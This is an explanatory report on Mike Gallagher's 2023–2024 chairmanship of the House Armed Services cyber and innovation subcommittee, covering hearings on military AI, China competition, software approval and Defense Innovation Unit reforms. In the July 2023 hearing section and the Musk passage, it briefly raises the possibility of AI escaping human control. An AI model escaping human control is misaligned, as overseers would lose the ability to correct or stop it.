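# Mike Gallagher's chairmanship of the House Armed Services Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation, 2023–2024

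## What did Gallagher chair, and what could the chairman do?

Mike Gallagher, a Republican from Green Bay, Wisconsin, chaired the House Armed Services Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation (CITI) from early 2023 until he resigned from Congress in April 2024. The subcommittee oversees the Pentagon's policy on artificial intelligence, software, cyber operations and research. Gallagher used the post to argue that the United States had to adopt military AI and commercial technology quickly to deter a war with China over Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. During the same period, he also led the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party (the China Select Committee).

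Armed Services is the House committee for defense policy. Its nearly sixty members divide the work among seven subcommittees. CITI covers AI, information technology, cyber security, cyber operations and the forces that carry them out. It also covers software purchasing, the military's use of the radio spectrum, and electronic warfare, which means jamming an enemy's signals and protecting one's own. Its science and technology responsibilities include the research budgets that belong to the Defense Department as a whole rather than to the Army, Navy or Air Force, except for missile defense research.

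CITI did not oversee most of the hardware for a war over Taiwan. At Gallagher's first hearing, retired rear admiral Mark Montgomery listed four things Congress could do right away: buy more long-range weapons to strike Chinese ships, spread missile defenses across the Pacific, store munitions in Taiwan, and train with Taiwan's forces. He noted that all four were outside CITI's jurisdiction (House Armed Services Committee, *The Future of War*, 2023).

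### Gallagher before the chairmanship

Gallagher served as a Marine intelligence officer from 2006 to 2013, deploying twice to Anbar province in Iraq, and then wrote a doctoral dissertation on the Truman and Eisenhower administrations and the Cold War. He entered the House in January 2017. His main credential in cyber policy was co-chairing the Cyberspace Solarium Commission with Senator Angus King of Maine. Congress set up the commission in 2018 to work out how the country should defend itself against cyberattacks, and later wrote many of its recommendations into the annual defense bill, so Gallagher already knew how to get proposals into that bill when he became chairman.

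Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chaired the full committee, made Gallagher chairman of the subcommittee at the start of 2023. Inside Cybersecurity's *House Armed Services names subcommittee leaders; Gallagher to head cyber panel* described him as a key player in filling the gap that retirements had left in cyber policy. The ranking member, or senior Democrat, was Ro Khanna, a progressive who represents part of Silicon Valley. He and Gallagher had entered Congress together and written an op-ed on reforming it.

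### The chairman's tools

A subcommittee chairman has some control over what officials must talk about and what Congress votes on, but he cannot give orders to anyone at the Pentagon.

The chairman chooses the subjects of hearings and most of the witnesses. He also leads the drafting of the subcommittee's portion, called the mark, of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy. He can press officials for information in public testimony, in closed briefings, or by having the committee order a report.

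The subcommittee could order reports from the Pentagon through an "item of special interest," which needs no agreement from the Senate because it goes into the report accompanying the bill rather than the bill itself. Potomac Officers Club's *House Points to Defense Failure to Utilize National Guard, Reserves for Cyber* gives an example from the CITI mark for fiscal 2024. The subcommittee complained that the military had done little to use the cyber skills of its part-time troops, and directed the Pentagon's cyber policy chief and the head of US Cyber Command to report by the end of May 2024. Such orders lack the force of law, but officials usually comply because they need the same committee's cooperation the next year.

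Gallagher could not easily pass a partisan mark. His panel had nine Republicans and eight Democrats, so one defection could defeat a party-line vote, and the committee's staff works for both parties. At the House Armed Services Committee's *Organizational Meeting for the 118th Congress* (2023), members adopted their rules, security procedures, oversight plan and staff list in 19 minutes without an amendment. Rogers boasted that other committees were "fighting like cats and dogs" over the same business.

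### How a provision becomes law

The NDAA for fiscal 2024, the only one that Gallagher took through the whole process as chairman, followed this route:

1. **Subcommittee.** The CITI Subcommittee took up its mark on 13 June 2023, according to the House Armed Services Committee's calendar. At this stage the text is closest to what the chairman wants.
2. **Full committee.** On 21 June the full committee combined the subcommittees' marks into one bill and amended it. Any member could add to the CITI portion. Michael Turner of Ohio, who did not sit on the subcommittee, proposed an order for a report on the military's language translators, in a package of amendments before the House Armed Services Committee (2023). In the same package Patrick Ryan, a New York Democrat who did sit on it, asked the Army to study a cyber auxiliary force.
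3. **The House.** The whole chamber debated the bill, added more amendments and passed it on 14 July.
4. **The Senate.** Senators passed their own version in July, and negotiators from the two chambers then had to produce a single text. A House provision with no counterpart in the Senate bill survives this stage only if the Senate's side accepts it. The leaders of both Armed Services committees announced that they had finished on 7 December, in a statement that appears in House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *FY24 NDAA Resources* (2023).
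5. **Law.** Both chambers passed the merged text the following week, and President Biden signed it on 22 December.

Gallagher's influence over the NDAA shrank at each step. He, his staff and Khanna could shape the subcommittee's mark almost alone, but by December the chairmen and ranking members of the two full committees had most of the say over the final bill. Adam Smith, the full committee's ranking member, said the NDAA had passed every year for about 63 years and called it the only legislation that does. That record makes it an attractive vehicle for an idea that would never get a vote alone.

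### Authorizing money and providing it

The NDAA can create an office, change the rules for buying software, or authorize the Pentagon to spend up to a set amount on a program, but Congress must pass a separate appropriations act to provide the money. A committee other than Armed Services has handled all appropriations in the House since 1920, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Report on the Activities of the Committee on Armed Services* (2022).

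Montgomery gave the subcommittee a recent example. The December 2022 NDAA authorized up to $300 million a year for munitions for Taiwan, but about a week later, he said, the appropriators provided none of it.

Late funding is a related problem. When Congress misses its budget deadline, it passes a continuing resolution, which holds spending to roughly the previous year's pattern and generally blocks new programs. William Keating, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked at the first hearing how much harm this does. Christian Brose, chief strategy officer of the defense technology company Anduril, answered that it hurts everyone, but makers of new technology most, because they have no established programs to provide income in the meantime.

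In 2018 Gallagher proposed merging the House committees that authorize spending with those that appropriate it, but the proposal was not adopted. Because the committees remained separate, he was better placed as chairman to change rules and organizations, which the NDAA can do by itself, than to get anything bought in quantity.

### DIU, CDAO and the valley of death

Two Pentagon offices come up often in Gallagher's work. One is the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), founded in 2015, which looks for commercial technology the military could use and contracts for it, usually with companies that do not depend on defense work.

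The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is responsible for speeding up the use of data, analytics and AI across the Defense Department. It deals mostly with the Pentagon's own data and software, while DIU deals mostly with companies.

The "valley of death" is the gap between a working prototype and a production contract. A small company can win a research award, build something that works, and run out of money while it waits for a military service to budget for the product.

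Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican on the subcommittee, thought the Pentagon's own structure was part of the cause. He counted at least seven bodies responsible for innovation under a single under secretary. Brose advised going through the research budget in detail, a job for the subcommittee itself, since some projects duplicated each other and commercial industry was already ten years ahead in others.

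### The hearing of 9 February 2023

Gallagher opened his first hearing by asking whether the Pentagon was ready for an invasion of Taiwan, which he said "has already begun in cyberspace." He then asked which technologies would matter most in a future war and what kept the military from adopting them quickly, especially the commercial ones. He also asked whether the armed services had a sensible structure for recruiting, training and equipping cyber forces.

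He also displayed three "commandments": hearings would start on time, questioning would stop at five minutes, and people would avoid acronyms and jargon as far as possible. A picture behind him showed the clock at the Green Bay Packers' Lambeau Field, which runs 15 minutes fast in honor of the coach Vince Lombardi. Lisa McClain of Michigan had arrived half an hour early, so she asked the first questions.

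All three witnesses came from outside government. Brose had run the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee before joining Anduril. Montgomery had been executive director of the Solarium Commission under Gallagher and King. Peter Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, had co-written *Ghost Fleet*, a future-war novel that Gallagher called one of his favorite books. The panel agreed with the chairman that the Pentagon was too slow, as was likely given the witnesses' backgrounds.

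Brose began his argument with what Gallagher called the "window of maximum danger," the coming years when China's leaders might feel undeterred. He said no decision by the sitting Congress could produce many more traditional ships and aircraft within that window. American forces relied on small numbers of large, expensive, crewed platforms, and China had spent years learning to destroy them and cut their communications. The fighting in Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh had shown that hiding on a battlefield was becoming nearly impossible, which favors a prepared defender over a force that has to travel a long way to attack.

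Brose proposed what he called a "moneyball" military, after the baseball strategy of winning with undervalued players. It would use large numbers of smaller, cheaper, more autonomous systems that commanders could accept losing, and software to connect them. The aim was to do to a Chinese invasion fleet what Ukraine had done to Russian forces. Brose said the money, technology and legal powers for this already existed.

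Anduril sells autonomous systems, so Brose was describing a market for his employer's products, though he may still have been right. The other witnesses had no such stake. McClain told Singer that carrying out even one of his 20 recommendations would be an accomplishment, and asked him to pick one. He chose small unmanned systems and smart sea mines for allies such as Taiwan. He thought the Pentagon wasn't buying them partly because it was attached to programs it had already paid for, and partly because companies made little profit on cheap systems unless they sold many, and didn't trust the military to buy that many.

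Brose was less definite about what his plan would replace. When Ryan asked what the military should give up, Brose named some surface warships, infantry fighting vehicles and older fighter aircraft as candidates, but he would not take old tools away from troops before new ones arrived. He also conceded to Nick LaLota of New York that the military had barely begun to work out how to organize and fight with autonomous systems, because it had too few of them to practice with. So the proposal would cost extra money at first, and its military value was still partly unproven.

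Montgomery described a shortage that a lack of innovation can't explain, because the weapon already existed and its production line was open. In his war games, the United States needed 1,000 to 1,200 long-range anti-ship missiles of one type, and the Navy and Air Force had 240. The Pentagon had been asking for 38 to 50 a year, and Congress had raised the number to 75. Montgomery said the military would not reach the target until 2045. That date fits the Pentagon's requests. At 75 a year, it would be closer to 2036, still far outside the window Brose described.

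### A separate cyber service?

In response to Gallagher's third question, Montgomery wanted the subcommittee to consider a new military service for cyber operations, much as Congress had created the Space Force. Under the existing system, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines each recruit and train people for Cyber Command, which directs operations. Montgomery said the services did this inconsistently and that the size of their contributions had hardly changed since 2010. Commanders expected readiness to improve after the combined force reached what the Pentagon calls full operational capability in 2018, but he thought it had stayed about the same.

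He rejected the defense that readiness in cyberspace is hard to measure, saying that Cyber Command had set good standards and the services were failing to meet them. He gave no readiness figures. Brose agreed that Congress should seriously consider a separate service.

Congress did not create a separate cyber force while Gallagher was chairman. It ordered an independent study of the idea in the fiscal 2025 NDAA, which became law in December 2024, after he had left.

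### The public hearings

The table draws on the committee's calendars and printed transcripts and on *Hearings*, a running list kept by the House Armed Services Committee Democrats. At the hearing of 22 March 2024, which the committee printed as *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025), Gallagher counted nine earlier hearings, which matches the table. The last hearing in the table took place less than two weeks before he left the House. The table omits the subtitles of two of the longest titles.

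| Date | Title |
|---|---|
| 9 February 2023 | The Future of War: Is the Pentagon Prepared to Deter and Defeat America's Adversaries? |
| 9 March 2023 | Defense in a Digital Era |
| 23 March 2023 | Science, Technology, and Innovation at the Department of Defense |
| Late March 2023 | Cyberspace Operations: Conflict in the 21st Century |
| 18 July 2023 | Man and Machine: Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield |
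| 20 September 2023 | Industry Perspectives on Defense Innovation and Deterrence |
| 19 October 2023 | Can it Work? Outside Perspectives on DoD's Replicator Program |
| 6 December 2023 | Back to the Future |
| 13 March 2024 | Too Critical to Fail: Getting Software Right in an Age of Rapid Innovation |
| 22 March 2024 | The Technology and AI Fight for 21st Century Operations in the Department of Defense |
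| 10 April 2024 | Cyber in an Era of Persistent Engagement |

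## Why did Gallagher see AI and software as central to competition with China?

Gallagher thought AI might decide the competition with China, and he expected the Chinese Communist Party to use a victory to perfect its surveillance state and export it. He was interested in software because the Pentagon could not use AI well while it discarded data and took months to approve software updates.

### The argument of 18 July 2023

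Gallagher made his fullest case in *Man and Machine* (2024), the House Armed Services Committee's transcript of a hearing on military AI. He had been reading about the Korean War, and he quoted the historian David Rees on the Western belief that armies should use machines to save their men's lives. He then hypothesized that AI could make war more destructive, keep American troops out of danger, or escape human control, a risk nobody had to worry about in the early Cold War.

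His argument about China can be put in four steps:

1. AI is a large part of the competition with China and may decide it.
2. If the Communist Party wins, it will probably use AI for surveillance and repression, and spread that model abroad.
3. Free countries "at least have the chance of using it for good."
4. So the United States has to lead.

He also put into the record an essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it, and he recommended Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "we win and they lose."

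The hearing's best evidence was about repression. Alexandr Wang, a witness, described how China had paid companies to develop facial recognition and then used it against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The witnesses said much less about whether Beijing would export its model of repression.

A week earlier Gallagher and Khanna had held a public conversation with Elon Musk, who believed that China was on "Team Humanity." Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, summarized Musk's argument as being that China's rulers could lose power to machines just as America's could, so the two countries were natural partners in preventing it. Gallagher was not persuaded, because he expected the Party to use AI for evil. But even a malevolent Party could share Musk's concern, since a government that wants total control has good reason to fear a machine it can't control. Wang sided with Gallagher, but he also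 told the hearing that Beijing would probably suppress language models because it could not censor them, which is some evidence for Musk's view.

Gallagher's argument supports leading in AI, but not necessarily putting speed before caution. A military that rushes unreliable AI into service may lose because of it. If machines can escape control, a hurried American system could also be as dangerous as a Chinese one. Gallagher raised the possibility of losing control in his opening statement but never weighed it against the danger of falling behind.

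The witnesses didn't weigh it either. Khanna asked about Musk's prediction that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, was five or six years away. Wang called the concept ill-defined, pointed out that current systems struggled with basic math, and said such forecasts distracted from more important matters. The other two witnesses called the timeline "aspirational." But by late 2026, AI systems had proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics.

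### What the witnesses wanted

Wang was the founder and chief executive of Scale AI, and the only witness who described selling AI to the Pentagon. His company prepared data for training AI models, and its customers included CDAO, the Army and the Air Force. He wanted the government to spend more on AI, gather and label the military's data in one place, test systems before using them, start new flagship projects, and train the workforce. Apart from the spending, Scale already worked in all of those areas. Wang complained that the Pentagon had started nothing comparable since Project Maven, begun in 2017 to analyze drone video with AI.

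Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compared the two countries on algorithms, data and hardware. A year earlier, he would have given the United States the lead in algorithms and China the lead in data, with hardware undecided. He now thought language models were shifting the advantage toward the United States, because Americans had invented most of the underlying science and the US government was restricting China's access to advanced chips. He came closest to arguing for speed, saying that safeguards mattered but that the government should manage risks rather than waste the opportunity by waiting for a perfect solution. Kitchen (2023) expressed more concern in his written statement, *AI Is a National Security Lifeline*, warning that AI systems can reach correct answers that nobody can explain, that people may defer to them too readily, and that weapons may come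 to choose and attack targets without direct human control.

Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot who testified in a personal capacity, thought the military could adopt AI both quickly and carefully. In *Testimony of Haniyeh Mahmoudian, Global AI Ethicist*, Mahmoudian (2023) urged faster adoption and warned that slow purchasing could leave the military with obsolete tools. But she also wrote that developers mostly did not use the methods they already had for finding bias, explaining a system's decisions and monitoring it in use. At the hearing, she argued that a standard review process would save time because the Pentagon could apply it to each new system. She wanted a human to make the judgment in lethal decisions.

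Gallagher also hoped to use the Pentagon's AI ethics principles in diplomacy. They require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. He asked Wang whether they could become a common framework, first for the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and NATO, and then for more countries. Wang agreed, and said the hard part was testing whether each system complied. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called the principles "real top-level stuff."

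There were two practical obstacles. Kitchen said the European Union was moving away from American policy, and that armies whose governments regulate AI differently would struggle to operate together. Singer had pointed out, in a written answer after the February hearing, that Britain's five principles for military AI differed from the five American ones.

### Three times or ten times?

Khanna said he understood that China was spending almost ten times as much on AI as the United States, as a percentage of its military budget. Wang said China was spending three times as much in total. Both can be true, because the American defense budget is so much larger. The Pentagon was requesting about $842 billion for fiscal 2024, while China had announced a defense budget of about $225 billion for 2023. Applying Wang's percentages to those budgets gives:

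| | Defense budget | Share spent on AI, according to Wang | Implied AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $842 billion | 0.1–0.2% | $0.8–1.7 billion |
| China | $225 billion | 1–2% | $2.3–4.5 billion |

China's share is ten times larger and its total about 2.7 times larger, so the two claims are consistent, though not necessarily accurate. Many analysts think China's official budget leaves out a good deal of military spending. If the true budget were 50% larger, a share ten times larger would mean spending about four times as much.

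Independent evidence suggests a smaller gap. In 2021 researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The Pentagon's AI request for fiscal 2024 was $1.8 billion. The Georgetown estimate is older and based on published purchasing records, so it may well be too low, but it gives little support to a three-to-one ratio.

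The claim also changed during the hearing. Wang first said that China was spending three times as much on AI as the US government, and later applied the same ratio to military AI alone. Slotkin then restated Khanna's percentage as a total, saying that China was investing "in some cases 10 times, the amount that we are." None of these figures included private money. When Richard McCormick, a Georgia Republican, raised the subject, Wang agreed that American companies were investing an "incredible sum," but said it would not by itself produce military systems.

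### Would censorship hold China back?

Wang expected Beijing to "squash" much of the technology behind language models because a chatbot can say almost anything and new Chinese rules required AI to follow socialist values. Kitchen hoped censorship would spoil the data Chinese developers used to train their models.

Wang's forecast was wrong, and Kitchen's hope was at best partly fulfilled. By December 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese, though they were some months behind the strongest American models. Censorship or limits on chips may explain part of that lag, but the lag alone is not enough to tell which. Wang had given the subcommittee a reason to doubt his prediction when he said that Americans invented the original techniques in computer vision and China then "quickly raced ahead."

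Open models also weaken the idea that one country could win the AI competition outright. Wang told Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, that language models would probably become available to nearly everyone, and cited one that the United Arab Emirates had released to the public. Wang thought the military advantage would go to whoever had the best military data.

### Arms control

At the subcommittee's first hearing, Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, had raised arms control as a different way to manage the competition. He noted that countries had negotiated extensively over nuclear arms control but had not even discussed it for AI. Without rules, he said, American values would still restrain the United States while its adversaries did as they liked. He also thought a well-chosen treaty could help a country win, since a limit on both sides' warheads favors the side whose warheads are more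 accurate.

The House Armed Services Committee's transcript shows little enthusiasm from the witnesses. Brose said the immediate problem was "actual arms generation." He wanted the United States to be open about how it built autonomous weapons, which would give it more standing to make demands of others, but he doubted that China would follow. He also thought the United States needed the weapons before it had anything to negotiate over.

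Montgomery was willing to talk to Russia and China but saw no way to check compliance, a problem that had already undermined discussions with Russia about cyber weapons. He distinguished weapons that need a person's decision to act, weapons that a person supervises, and weapons that act alone. He said American forces operated the first kind and should be able to build the third, because a machine acting alone decides much faster. If both sides reason that way, each will build weapons without human control for fear that the other has them, which is the outcome Moulton wanted rules to prevent.

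Singer wrote that AI might help inspectors detect treaty violations, but he was less hopeful about the politics. He thought Russia and China might sign an agreement and ignore it, and that other countries might doubt American promises because Washington's own principles had loopholes.

The two governments took up the subject in the autumn of 2026. After a September summit, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (Axios, September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met again in November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that no written statement from the talks contained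 that agreement. The agreement Bessent described therefore did nothing to solve the verification problem Montgomery had raised.

### CDAO's promises

Gallagher first questioned the Pentagon's technology chiefs at a hearing on 9 March 2023. In the House Armed Services Committee's record of the hearing, *Defense in a Digital Era* (2024), he quotes an Australian Strategic Policy Institute report that China led in high-impact research across most critical technologies, including parts of AI, and says he fears the United States is losing in key areas. Craig Martell, the first head of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, disagreed about AI. He thought the United States was as far ahead as anyone in talent and technology, though China was working harder on its data. When Representative Matt Gaetz pressed him, Martell said he was not an expert on China.

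Martell, who had led machine learning teams at technology companies, made data his priority. He wanted any command to be able to find and use information from any service, and private companies to build applications on top of it. This was CDAO's part in Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons. Gallagher asked whether Martell had studied two earlier programs with similar aims that had failed. Martell said he had "tried very hard to ignore history" to avoid absorbing old habits.

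Gallagher asked how he should judge CDAO the next time Martell testified. Martell proposed measuring how quickly troops could use a new tool and how many decisions commanders based on data, and he rejected counting meetings or dollars. He admitted that he did not yet know how to measure everything he needed to.

Gallagher followed up in writing about spreading Maven's tools to more military commands. Martell replied that CDAO had $36.8 million for this in fiscal 2023, enough for a limited trial, and that demand far exceeded it. He was requesting $225.5 million for 2024, which would also cover the data system and a series of experiments.

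### Why military software is slow

On 13 March 2024 Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, chaired a hearing with three outside experts, and Gallagher submitted a written question. The House Armed Services Committee's *Too Critical to Fail* (2024) explains two causes of delay.

One is security approval. Before the military can run a program, an official has to judge it safe enough to use and grant it an "authority to operate." Gallagher wrote that getting an update approved took several months at best. Ellen Lord, formerly the Pentagon's top purchasing official, said the same software went through the process repeatedly because the services and agencies did not accept one another's approvals. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said a company could spend $1 million on a single approval, and that some companies then used their approvals to lock in the government as a customer.

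The experts favored continuous approval, in which automated checks test each update as it arrives. Richard Murray, a Caltech professor, thought any wait longer than about a day was a problem. Lord told Gallagher that the Pentagon should move all its software to the new method within three years, and that the technology already existed.

The other cause is that the Pentagon often buys software as if it were hardware. It fixes detailed requirements, runs a long competition, and years later receives a product that may already be obsolete. Murray wanted the Pentagon to pay for a permanent team that keeps improving the software. He made an exception for code that should rarely change, such as an aircraft's flight controls.

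Patt used Ukraine to show the danger of delay. Ukrainian radios worked for about three weeks before the Russians found a countermeasure and someone had to reprogram them. The success rate of Excalibur, a guided artillery shell, fell from 70 percent to 6 percent within months as electronic warfare improved. These examples support Gallagher's urgency better than the spending figures did, because they show that leaving software unchanged can be riskier than updating it. They support faster testing, though, and none of the experts proposed to stop testing.

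None of this was new. Murray had co-chaired a 2019 study of military software that he said largely rephrased a 1987 report, which had found more than 30 earlier studies. Lord blamed a fear of failure inside the Pentagon and told members that Congress was partly responsible because it tended to punish mistakes without asking what officials had learned from them.

### A year later

Martell came back on 22 March 2024, about three weeks before he was due to leave his job. Gallagher opened by saying that a year of new policies and directives on AI, network security and software seemed "to have made little progress." He said no adversary appeared as formidable as the Pentagon's own resistance to change.

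Gallagher again asked which measures Martell should be judged on. Martell cited a "massive increase in demand for getting it right," according to the House Armed Services Committee's transcript. He said officers who had been baffled by his talk of data a year earlier now understood it and wanted more. That may have been a real achievement, but it was not one of the two measures he had proposed in 2023, and he gave no overall figures for those.

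Martell did have some results. In command experiments, engineers sat beside officers and changed the software within days. CDAO's purchasing marketplace had produced 65 contracts with companies new to defense and 75 with small businesses, many of them in 30 to 60 days. Gallagher also asked about reports of poor results in staff surveys. Martell said he had merged four organizations with different cultures and had at first put getting things done ahead of communicating with his staff. He took responsibility for that.

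Moulton said the Pentagon was throwing away data from many F-35 missions for lack of storage, and that he could fix a storage shortage on his own phone in a couple of hours. Martell could not say when this would stop, and afterward referred the question to the F-35 program. Wang had told the July hearing that the military produced 22 terabytes of data a day and wasted most of it, and that collecting it could give America an "insurmountable" advantage. A single large hard drive could hold a day's data in 2023, so the obstacle is more likely to be organization than the cost of storage. Such a modest volume also makes the promised advantage hard to believe.

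Martell was more cautious about generative AI, which produces text and other content, than most of the subcommittee's witnesses. He said checking its output took a lot of mental effort, so it was dangerous to let novices use it in place of experts. He preferred to give it to people who already knew the job. Gaetz replied that he saw many novices performing like experts with these tools, and that he used one chatbot to check another. Martell was comfortable with using generative AI only where someone could easily verify the answer.

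Martell also objected to companies selling AI as a single thing with which "if we have it, we win, and if they have it, we lose." Gallagher's argument began with a similar claim. Martell thought the Pentagon should compare itself with China one use of AI at a time. He also thought it should keep checking its systems after delivery, because a model trained in peacetime gets worse as a war changes the conditions it learned from. He said the Pentagon was not doing this well, and that after shipping its models "we just continue to believe" in them.

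## How did Gallagher try to speed up the Pentagon's use of new technology, and what became law?

In September 2022, a few months before he became chairman, Gallagher published an article arguing that commanders needed equipment "that can be fielded now — not in a decade." He favored dual-use technology, meaning products that sell to both civilian and military customers. These could reach troops in one or two years, and he wanted the Pentagon to increase its use of commercial technology about tenfold, as Thomas recounted in *Gallagher Advances Agenda to Accelerate Near-Term Defense Technology* (2023).

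Gallagher criticized the Pentagon for relying on the Small Business Innovation Research program, which it funded with about $2 billion a year. He thought the program spread its money too thinly. A company's grants usually came to a little over $1 million, and only about 10 percent of the companies produced something new for the military. He preferred the Defense Innovation Unit and Special Operations Command, which he thought had the right powers to find and contract for commercial products.

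The record of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) looks much better. DIU (2023) reported that 47 percent of its projects had moved into military use, including 17 in fiscal 2022, its best year. According to CNAS (2024), a think tank, the contracts for those 17 were worth up to $1.3 billion, or about $76 million each.

But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Gallagher was counting companies and DIU was counting projects. DIU also starts with a problem that some part of the military wants solved, while the small-business program pays for early tests of ideas that may not work. A War on the Rocks article defending those early grants argued that the government should test as many technologies as it can and take only a few to the prototype stage. If so, a 10 percent success rate may be acceptable. Gallagher's argument about the next stage was stronger, because a company with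 a working product needs far more than $1 million to manufacture it. A later bill, the INNOVATE Act, proposed to close that funding gap within the small-business program by letting the Pentagon match private investment with awards of up to $30 million, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

### DIU's fall and recovery

DIU, created in 2015, at first reported to the Secretary of Defense. It then moved under the under secretary for research and engineering, where it struggled to build a budget. Before leaving in the fall of 2022, its director, Michael Brown, complained that the Pentagon was neglecting the unit and that the unit was losing staff to other offices. Gallagher and Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, campaigned for more money. Congress gave DIU $112 million for fiscal 2023, more than they had asked for.

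Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin put DIU back under his control in a memo of 4 April 2023, MeriTalk reported. Doug Beck, an Apple executive and Navy reservist, became its director in May.

### Sixteen years for one device

Gallagher opened the hearing of 23 March 2023 with a chart about a device that protected troops from roadside bombs. A commercial version had worked in the field in 2007. The House Armed Services Committee's *Science, Technology, and Innovation at the Department of Defense* (2024) gives his account of what happened next:

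| Step | Years |
|---|---|
| Writing a formal requirement | 6 |
| Planning and budgeting | 5 |
| Building a prototype through DIU | 2 |
| Contracting for production | 3 |

William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief buyer, did not know the case but thought DIU had done its job. He said a purchase needs an approved requirement, money in the right year and a contractor ready to start, and that nobody below the deputy secretary controlled all three. He would have written the contract so that a successful prototype went straight into production. He said the Pentagon did not do that nearly enough, partly because development and production money come from different accounts.

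Gallagher complained that the Pentagon wasn't aggressively using the faster ways to buy that Congress had already given it. LaPlante replied that one fast route had 133 active programs, worth almost $60 billion over five years, and that the Pentagon had spent about $20 billion in fiscal 2020 through flexible contracts called other transactions. He conceded that these methods still covered a minority of purchases.

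Dale Strong, an Alabama Republican, asked how many research programs had failed to reach the troops in the previous five years. Heidi Shyu, the under secretary for research and engineering, said she didn't have the data and was still working out how to define success. This made it hard to tell whether reform was working. Gallagher called the bomb-protection case "the norm, not the exception" and said new equipment took between 9 and 26 years on average to reach troops. That figure does not show how many projects never reached them.

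### The mark and its fate

The subcommittee passed its mark on 13 June 2023. In a statement that WisPolitics published, Gallagher said the mark focused defense leaders on "actually integrating commercial technology—not just developing it."

The mark required DIU's director to report directly to the Secretary of Defense. Austin had already arranged this, but a later secretary could have reversed it with another memo. The provision became law in a stronger form as section 913 of the NDAA. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the director reports to the Secretary "without intervening authority" and can advise the Secretary without clearing the advice with anyone. DIU also became the Pentagon's main point of contact for startups and venture capital investors.

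One House proposal would have gone further by making the heads of the armed services' own innovation offices report to DIU's director, but War on the Rocks noted that the Senate's bill had no similar provision. The enacted law lets DIU choose, fund and monitor projects for those offices, but doesn't put DIU in charge of them. The law took effect in June 2024, about two months after Gallagher left Congress.

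Gallagher's most ambitious proposal was to turn Shyu's position, under secretary for research and engineering, into an under secretary for "technology integration and innovation." The change would have made access to commercial technology one of the job's main duties and required future holders to have experience in investment, in commercial work or in moving prototypes into production. Congress had created the position in 2016 to separate research from the purchasing bureaucracy. In the final law, Congress kept the existing title. The law assigns DIU much of the commercial work that Gallagher wanted to give the under secretary.

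The mark also required a yearly report dividing research money between "incremental" projects, expected to enter service within five years, and "transformational" ones that would take longer. In March, Gallagher had asked Shyu how much of her budget would produce something in two to five years, and she had described a program of experiments without giving a figure. The report would have required a figure, but its definition was crude because a simple product stuck in a slow buying process would count as transformational, even if a company already sold it.

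It is unclear what became of this report. The same is true of a review of whether DIU had enough staff, measures for tracking which technologies reached the troops, and a plan for a board of venture investors. Thomas thought minor provisions like these usually had a good chance of surviving, but negotiators drop or rewrite many of them.

None of the five provisions Gallagher highlighted was specifically about AI. In the full committee, Andy Kim proposed that the Pentagon brief Congress if it changed Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc #1* (2023). Section 251 of the final law requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change but doesn't prevent it from making one.

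At the March hearing, Shyu said the new Office of Strategic Capital needed authority to help small suppliers borrow money for factory equipment. This was not on Gallagher's list, but Khanna offered to put it in that year's NDAA. The final law made the office permanent and created a loan program, Rittenberg reported.

### DIU's billion dollars

DIU's new rank would have had little effect with a budget of about $100 million, roughly what the Pentagon requested for fiscal 2024. In March 2024 Congress gave it nearly ten times that amount. C4ISRNET (2024), counting several accounts, put the total at $983 million, up from $191 million the year before. DiNardo, in *DIU to spend almost half of $1 billion congressional FY-24 funding* (2024), used a narrower count of $946 million, $842 million more than the Pentagon had requested. About $589 million was for getting technology to troops, a purpose for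 which the Pentagon had requested no DIU money, according to Defense Daily's *Congressional Appropriators Bet Big On DIU In FY ’24 Appropriations Bill*.

Gallagher's committee could not provide this money. The increase came from Ken Calvert, a California Republican who led the House's defense appropriators. Calvert planned to build up a "hedge" of commercial equipment in case the traditional weapons programs fell short, according to AIP's *Appropriators Square Off Over Defense Innovation Reform*. Senate appropriators worried that the Pentagon already had too many innovation programs, but the House got most of what it wanted. Gallagher had helped make the case for DIU when its budget was small, and he had campaigned for a much smaller sum.

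### "Groundhog Day"

On 20 September 2023 Gallagher asked three company heads why the valley of death never went away. He said that every year he heard a defense secretary give the same speech about it, then went to the same dinners with the same people to complain about it, and he compared this to the film *Groundhog Day*. He had wanted two of the largest contractors at the hearing, but only Lockheed Martin came. Khanna said he was disappointed that Raytheon hadn't.

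Brian Schimpf, the chief executive of Anduril, said it had never been easier for a new company to get money for research or a prototype, but that the Pentagon then split its money among perhaps 40 projects and bought none of them in quantity. He wanted competitions between working products, with a large production contract for the winner. Gallagher said discussions always reached this point, and wanted to know why the Pentagon could not make bigger bets on fewer technologies. "Do we need to force them to do this thing?" he asked. "Otherwise, we're just giving out SBIRs participation trophies." SBIRs are small-business grants.

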